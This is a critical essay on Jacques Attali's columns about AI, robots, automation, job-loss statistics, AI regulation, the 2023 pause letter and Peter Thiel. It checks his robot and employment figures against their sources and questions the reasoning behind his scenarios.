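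Rismanchian and colleagues found a similar pattern on an American mathematics platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to enter. In supervised tests, they also did worse on the easily pasted problems relative to those with graphs. Students who use AI to understand new material tend to do better than those who use it to produce the work, though neither use helps consistently. Attali never distinguishes between these two uses, though doing so would have let him reconcile his hopes for AI tutors with his fear that technology leaves less time for deep learning.

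### Three paths for a robotised world

Attali mentions the AI tutors in one sentence of a column about a much longer process he calls artificialization, in which humans hand over to made objects what their bodies and minds used to do. It began with the stick used as a lever and the stone carved into a knife, and continued with the wheel, the watermill and the steam engine. Alongside these tools came agriculture, which produced plants and animals that would never have existed without people, and later genetically modified seeds and vertical farms. Attali says a new wave is now beginning, in which AI replaces the brain and robots replace the body.

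The word covers two different things. A watermill takes over work that people used to do by hand, whereas a new breed of wheat replaces something natural with something man-made. Only the first has much to do with autonomy. Attali puts both in one story, which makes the loss of nature and the loss of human control look like a single process, though someone might reasonably fear only one of them.

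Attali's facts about robots are also loose. He writes that "more than a million" industrial robots had been installed by 2025, then calls them "these humanoid machines". The true number is far higher, and few of them look human. Euronews' *Cinq millions de robots travaillent désormais en usine* (2026) reports that more than five million industrial robots were working in factories by September 2026, and contrasts these useful machines with the humanoids that get the publicity. By then, the robot maker Boston Dynamics had suspended its plans for a stock market listing, and Beijing was slowing down listings by humanoid companies.

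Attali writes that Chinese factories already produce robots with nobody in the workshop, and that AI systems can improve other AI systems. He expects robots to redesign themselves on principles their makers could never have imagined, so that "robots will give birth to robots." Neither example is as close to this as he suggests. An unstaffed factory still builds what engineers designed, and software that improves software, of the kind Anthropic has described, doesn't mine the metals or make the chips that a new robot needs.

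Attali sees three possible trajectories. In "consent to servitude", machines take on more and more tasks until all of humanity resembles the idle aristocracy of past centuries, comfortable and "gradually stripped of meaning". Progress and the future no longer belong to humans. In "rampant polarization", very few people own the machines, and the rest have nothing left to sell in the labour market. He predicts extreme violence over the distribution of wealth, the rise of movements hostile to technology, and ecological disasters. In "augmented democracy", taxes, shared ownership, a universal basic income and much shorter working hours spread the gains, and people have time for love, politics, spirituality and art. He thinks this last path would need immediate regulation and global governance, and finds it hard to imagine in today's world.

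The polarization scenario is the only one with a clear mechanism. If machines do the work, income goes to their owners, and workers lose both their wages and their bargaining power. Attali doesn't say who would buy what the machines produce.

How comfort would lead to servitude is much less clear, and Attali mostly asserts that it does. His only support is the comparison with aristocrats, which is weak. Many aristocrats lived without working and still governed, fought wars and collected art, and some found plenty of meaning in it. Their servants did not usually take control of history. The comparison might show that idleness can be empty, but it doesn't show that idleness leads to a loss of control.

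Attali's third scenario adds to the difficulty, because there too machines do most of the work and people have far more free time, yet they find meaning in it. So comfort alone can't be what makes life meaningless. Fair distribution can't fully explain the difference either, because he describes all of humanity as served and comfortable in the first scenario. The remaining differences are how people use their time and whether they still make the important decisions, and he doesn't explain what would push them one way or the other.

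Attali could have made a better argument. People who stop practising a skill tend to lose it, and people who never learn it can't judge whether a machine is doing the job well. They may keep the formal right to overrule the machine but have no basis for using it. The Canadian beginners who couldn't explain their programs were in this position on a small scale. A programming exercise is weak evidence about the fate of humanity, but this argument would at least connect comfort to a loss of control.

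### Virtual lives for those who are not rich

Attali returned to the subject on 4 December 2026 in *Avec un milliard de robots humanoïdes en service en 2030* ("With a billion humanoid robots in service in 2030"). He asks which objects people will want and how those objects will shape society. He looks only as far as 2050 and sets aside the collapse of humanity, which he considers "not altogether improbable".

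Attali predicts that by 2050, robots equipped with AI will be able to do at least two thirds of what humans can do today. They will fight fires, clear mines, and drive trucks, trains and planes. Applications and robots will be able to partly or entirely replace farmers, shopkeepers, bankers, lawyers and interpreters. New jobs will appear for engineers who build and maintain the machines, and for experts who spot faint early signs of change, set strategy and give care.

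He doesn't explain whether the two thirds are a share of tasks, working hours or occupations, and the choice can change the result several times over, as it did in the Goldman Sachs figures from 2023. He is also undecided about care. In the spring he described robots that already comforted the elderly and applications that gave psychological support to millions. In December he included care among the things he thought machines would not yet be able to do, although he still expected them to help look after people with disabilities.

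In the column, Attali predicts that the richest will continue to have real services and travel in person, while everyone else will have to make do with living "the same adventures" virtually. They will play against holograms and robot partners, train with a virtual coach, or take part in a re-enactment of a historical event. They will control some of this by thought, through brain-machine interfaces, which doctors already use to restore speech or movement to paralysed patients.

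Attali says the Chinese Communist Party is pursuing this future to make up for a low birth rate and to keep an uncertain population too occupied to revolt, and that large American companies are pursuing it for profit. The low birth rate is a plausible reason to want robots in factories and care homes, but he offers no evidence for the much stronger claim that the Party wants them to distract people from revolt.

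The result combines two of his spring scenarios. A few people own the machines, as in polarization, and the others are amused and passive, as in servitude. This combination is more coherent than either scenario alone, because it explains why the violence he predicted in the spring might not come. But his economics conflict with his prediction about travel. If robots drive the trains and fly the planes, real journeys should become cheaper. Most people would be stuck with virtual ones only if something else, such as scarce energy, kept prices up, or if most people lost their incomes.

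### A billion humanoids by 2030?

Attali writes that a billion humanoid robots will be in service as early as 2030, including 300 million in China and 80 million in the United States, and that 90% will have industrial or commercial uses. The American bank Morgan Stanley projects nearly the same figures, but for 2050.

| | Attali, December 2026 | Morgan Stanley, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids in use worldwide | 1 billion | more than 1 billion |
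| In China | 300 million | 302.3 million |
| In the United States | 80 million | 77.7 million |
| Industrial and commercial use | 90% | about 90% |
| Date | 2030 | 2050 |

Four matches are too many for coincidence, so Attali or one of his sources almost certainly took the numbers from Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) or a later version and got the year wrong. The bank had not brought its date forward by May 2026, when it still expected a billion humanoids by 2050, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* reports that the bank expects slow adoption until the mid-2030s, with just 13 million in use by 2035.

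Morgan Stanley has been too cautious about the short term. In January 2026 it expected China to ship 14,000 humanoids that year, then doubled the figure, and in June raised it to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). Even so, putting 300 million robots into service in China by the end of 2030 is out of reach. Shipments would have to grow about 8.5-fold every year from 50,000 in 2026. In 2030 alone, Chinese factories would need to make some 265 million robots, nearly three times the number of motor vehicles the world produces in a year. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid and whose forecasts are rarely cautious, predicts more than a billion within ten years, or by around 2036, according to Gomez (2026), in *Elon Musk says robots could outnumber humans*.

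Correcting the date removes the urgency of the headline but leaves most of the column intact, since Attali sets his main predictions in 2050. The rest of Morgan Stanley's projection complicates his picture of robots entering people's homes. The bank expects only about 10% of American households to own a humanoid in 2050, ranging from 3% of those earning $50,000 to $75,000 a year to 33% of those earning more than $200,000. It expects 3% of Chinese households to have one. Prices may fall faster than the bank assumed, since the Chinese maker Unitree already sells its robots for about $25,000 on average. If the bank is roughly right, though, the rich will be the most likely to have household robots as well as real holidays.

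## Rules, pauses and the companies

Attali does not appear to have backed a pause or halt in AI development. He has asked for a global charter, checks on technology companies and worldwide governance of AI.

### The pause letter

He had an early chance to do so. On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published the pause letter. It asked AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* (2023). Les Echos' *Lettre ouverte des 1100 personnalités*, a French text published the same day, warned that systems able to compete with human intelligence pose grave risks and that laboratories were racing each other instead of planning carefully. "ChatGPT 25" appeared in the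 same newspaper two days later, so Attali had probably seen the letter.

Bengio, who signed the letter, explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, which nobody had built yet. Critics often assumed it went further. Bengio wanted time to understand such systems and write rules, and said he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier, before progress sped up unexpectedly. He had only slim hopes that the companies would slow down, but he suspected that many people inside them wanted regulation, because less cautious firms had been gaining an advantage since ChatGPT.

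Bengio and Attali both thought AI needed an international agreement. Bengio thought the world had succeeded in regulating nuclear weapons and could do the same for AI, while Attali cited nuclear weapons as a reason to expect failure. A pause would have been easier to arrange than Attali's global charter, because a few laboratories could have agreed to it among themselves, whereas the charter needs nearly every state to agree.

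No signature or comment by Attali was found on the open letter calling for a pause. His name on an early copy would be weak evidence that he signed, because the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's open letter calling for a pause* (2023) acknowledges that people maliciously added false names before the official launch. The laboratories continued to train larger models after the letter.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute also called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and "strong public buy-in", according to its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* at one point listed more than 71,000 signatures. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a "proposal to require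 adequate safety measures", according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. No sign turned up that Attali supported this call either, or that he contributed to the debate about slowing AI down that revived in autumn 2026.

In one 2026 column, Attali writes that AI "seems out of control", as one item in a list of reasons for despair that also includes the climate and biodiversity. We can't infer from this whether he supports a pause, because someone can hold that view and still oppose one, for example if they expect rival countries to ignore it.

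### AI as a hammer

In an undated column on his website, Attali compares AI to a hammer, which people can use to build or to destroy, and contrasts an economy of life with an economy of death. The tone is much calmer than in "ChatGPT 25". Laporte (2023) reported the same comparison and contrast in La Tribune on 29 November 2023, so the column probably dates from around then.

Attali starts by writing that people in every period think theirs is unique, and that fire, the wheel, printing and the steam engine changed the world long before AI. He says societies used each of them well or badly, depending on their ethics. He makes an exception for a few inventions, such as painkillers and the contraceptive pill, which he seems to consider hard to misuse. Painkillers are a poor example, because opioid painkillers set off an epidemic of addiction in the United States. A few paragraphs later, Attali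 himself lists "more addictive drugs" among the things AI should not help to design.

He then describes AI as the latest technique for making predictions. Farmers, augurs and meteorologists all made forecasts from past experience, and power has always belonged to those who could predict or who employed people who could, such as generals who consulted augurs and financiers who consult analysts. For more than a century, people have been quantifying what forecasters once judged by intuition, and AI is the current result. It can already predict when a machine will break down, how demand will change, and how customers, patients and students will behave.

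That describes older machine-learning systems well, but it suits ChatGPT less well. A language model does technically make predictions, because it calculates which word is likely to come next, but people use it to write and to program. An agent built on such a model also takes actions, unlike a hammer. The comparison doesn't account for the software Attali had imagined in March 2023, which sends emails on its own initiative.

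Attali also says AI will remain incapable of predicting major disruptions, because past data narrowly limit what it can analyse. This is partly reasonable, since a system that has learned from ordinary years has little information about unprecedented events. But people learn from the past too, and he gives no evidence that they predict disruptions better. Attali publishes long-range forecasts himself, so he has some stake in the question.

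Attali is less calm about biology. He imagines AI that invents molecules or genetic changes, connected to robots that produce them. Together they could create living things from animal, plant and human cells with no human involved and no moral barriers. He says only that this is possible, and quotes the fabulist La Fontaine's remark that we don't believe in evil until it has come.

For now, Attali proposes judging each use of AI by whether it serves the economy of life or the economy of death. By this test, AI that helps extract more oil or design more addictive foods and games serves the economy of death, while AI that improves medicine, education, water management, renewable energy or democracy serves the economy of life.

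A company that uses software to design molecules, for example, passes the test if it is looking for a new antibiotic and fails if it is trying to make an opioid more addictive. People can judge both cases without knowing how the software works, which is an advantage. The test is less helpful with an addictive opioid that relieves cancer pain, because the company can't know in advance how much of it doctors will give to dying patients and how much dealers will sell to teenagers.

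The same software can also be turned from helpful to harmful uses very quickly. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, describes an example. Their molecule generator normally penalised toxicity. When they set it to reward toxicity instead, it proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They didn't make any of them. By Attali's test, the program's usual work would be acceptable and the experiment's output would not. But the test can be applied only once there is a use to judge, which may be too late, so it can't settle whether the company should share the program, or with whom.

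That is the main gap in the hammer column. The pause letter addresses it by asking whether to build certain systems at all, before anyone knew what people would do with them. Bengio also classified whole systems rather than single uses. He wanted public money for AI dedicated to health research or the climate, which he thought far less likely to be misused than a general system such as GPT-4. His approach avoids watching every user, but Urbina's program was a health research system, so that label isn't a reliable sign of safety.

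### Who would enforce the rules?

Attali wants "transparency at every stage" and competent checks and balances so that somebody can apply his test. He doesn't want to leave the decision to technologists, the companies that employ them or the financial markets that profit from them, but he doesn't say who should make it instead.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that make general-purpose models to document them, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. Both Attali and the Act distinguish between uses of AI, but the Act does so by their effects on safety and fundamental rights, not by whether they belong to what he calls the economy of life or the economy of death. It bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, which might cover the worst addictive games, but it doesn't ban software that helps an oil company find oil. The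 EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring.

In spring 2026, Attali went further, calling for immediate regulation of corporations "whose power exceeds that of most states" and for global governance of AI, neuroscience and robotics. He doesn't say how he compares a company's power with a state's. According to Axios' *New global order* (2026), the hosts of the June 2026 G7 summit seated the heads of America's dominant AI companies like national leaders, which shows the companies' status. But governments can still tax, fine or ban companies, which have no equivalent power over governments.

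If Attali is right about the AI companies' power, most states are too weak to enforce the rules he wants. That leaves the strongest ones, above all the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based. So far, the White House has relied on its voluntary accord with AI companies.

Attali's opening example shows how hard global governance would be. He describes swarms of AI-piloted drones that neutralised several Russian infantry units in spring 2026 without putting any Ukrainian soldiers at risk. A country at war would be very reluctant to give up such a weapon. The AI Act doesn't restrict these weapons, because it exempts military uses.

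In August 2026, Attali listed seven threats to France and the world. He mentioned AI under two of them, economic concentration and automation. The others were French public debt, the global financial system, climate change, joint aggression by Russia and China, and racism. He did not list the possibility of AI systems turning against humanity, which had greatly worried him in March 2023.

As evidence of concentration, Attali says that the value of mergers and acquisitions rose by 41% in the first five months of the year, while their number rose by only 2%. The average deal was therefore about 38% bigger. Deals worth more than $10 billion had become 52% more common over the past year. He says this proves that wealth is passing to fewer players. That claim is too strong, because higher share prices also make deals bigger. Merger activity is also a poor measure of concentration in AI. OpenAI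 and Anthropic became large mainly by raising money and training models, so a strict merger policy would have done little to stop them.

Attali proposes a global competition policy on the scale of the largest mergers. He thinks neither the American antitrust authorities nor the European Commission will soon be able to contain these companies, but he doesn't suggest who could. Governments would have to create a world competition authority, since none exists, and they disagree about how to treat their own national champions.

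He also calls for "massive training", apparently to prepare people for the professions that AI will not eliminate. This is the most practical of his demands, because a single government could organise it without waiting for a treaty. But choosing the professions would be difficult. Attali names none in the column, and in 2023 he expected AI to threaten the highly skilled work that governments usually train people for.

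### The job figures

Attali supports the call for training with two statistics, and both are wrong or misleading. He says the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that four million jobs in France, "a quarter of the workforce", are at high risk of disappearing. About 30 million people work in France, so four million is roughly 13%.

The quarter may come from the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2023*, which estimated that about 27% of employment in OECD countries was in occupations at high risk of automation. That figure covered all automation technologies, including AI. "High risk" meant that machines could take over many of the skills an occupation needs, not that the jobs were forecast to disappear.

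He also writes that the International Monetary Fund expects 40% of jobs worldwide to be "affected or even eliminated". The IMF's figure, from January 2024, is for jobs exposed to AI, where AI could do or assist with a significant part of the work. Many of these workers might become more productive and earn more. In rich countries, where the IMF put exposure at about 60%, it thought roughly half of the exposed jobs might benefit. The figure therefore supports "affected" but not "eliminated". Attali made a similar mistake in 2023, when he described a quarter of work tasks as a quarter of jobs.

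### Thiel and the builders

In the hammer column, Attali calls the people who build AI "Panglossian technologists", after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists through one disaster after another that everything is for the best. He is accusing them of foolish optimism, whereas in his column on the investor Peter Thiel he accuses them of wanting power.

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. He was also Facebook's first outside investor, though Attali calls him a founder. On 26 January 2026 he spoke in Paris at the Académie des sciences morales et politiques, part of the Institut de France. His talk was titled "Knowledge shall be increased", a phrase from the Book of Daniel, according to the Académie's *Lettreinfo 934* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025 and repeated them near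 the Vatican in March 2026.

Thiel thinks the modern Antichrist would be someone who promises safety. According to another article in Fortune (2026), he spoke in leaked recordings of a "Luddite who wants to stop all science", and he has called the climate activist Greta Thunberg one of the Antichrist's "legionnaires". He also sees growing reliance on supranational bodies as a sign that the modern era is ending. In Attali's summary, Thiel believes that holding back science will lead to a totalitarian world government and then catastrophe.

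Attali replies that Thiel caricatures both Jewish and Christian ideas of evil. In Christian thought, he says, the Antichrist imitates the good by promising order, peace and security while destroying freedom. In his view, Silicon Valley wants to escape regulation and take power from states, and uses theology to present a business dispute as a struggle for civilisation. He writes that it controls flows of money and information but cannot answer the simple question "In the name of what are we doing this?"

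This may be a fair account of Thiel's motives, but it doesn't answer his argument. A world authority strong enough to stop a dangerous technology everywhere could also abuse its power, and nobody could move abroad to escape it. This objection applies especially to Attali, who has wanted a planetary rule of law for years and in 2017 imagined an international police force to protect his charter. He never explains how people would control such a body.

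Attali concedes that the arguments of Thiel and his peers "are not without merit", because democracy and the market can't give a society its ideals. He wants Europe to name its own ideals, and proposes social rights, human rights, fundamental freedoms, a taste for risk and a "refusal of fear". Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel, argues in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* that old models help people think about new problems. Attali would probably agree, since he spends much of the column correcting Thiel's use of such models.

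Attali also treats Thiel as speaking for all of "GAFA and Silicon Valley" (GAFA is French shorthand for Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon), who in Attali's view find any caution about innovation unacceptable. The industry is more divided than that. Bengio thought many people in AI companies wanted regulation, and Anthropic has itself warned that humans might lose control of AI. Attali can't draw such distinctions because he hardly mentions the companies that make the leading models. The hammer column, the Thiel column and his demands of spring and August 2026 don't name OpenAI, Anthropic or the French AI company Mistral, and they include Google only as the G in "GAFA".

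Mistral would be the most interesting company for him to discuss. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argues on Mistral AI's European website that Europe's dependence on foreign technology threatens its economy, its influence and even its democratic freedoms, and that Europe should build its own AI. Mensch has a commercial interest in saying so, but Attali wants much the same thing when he calls for a "frantic search for liberating sovereignty". This aim can conflict with regulation, because rules strict enough to restrain the American companies would also apply to Mistral, which is smaller and has less money to spend on complying with them.
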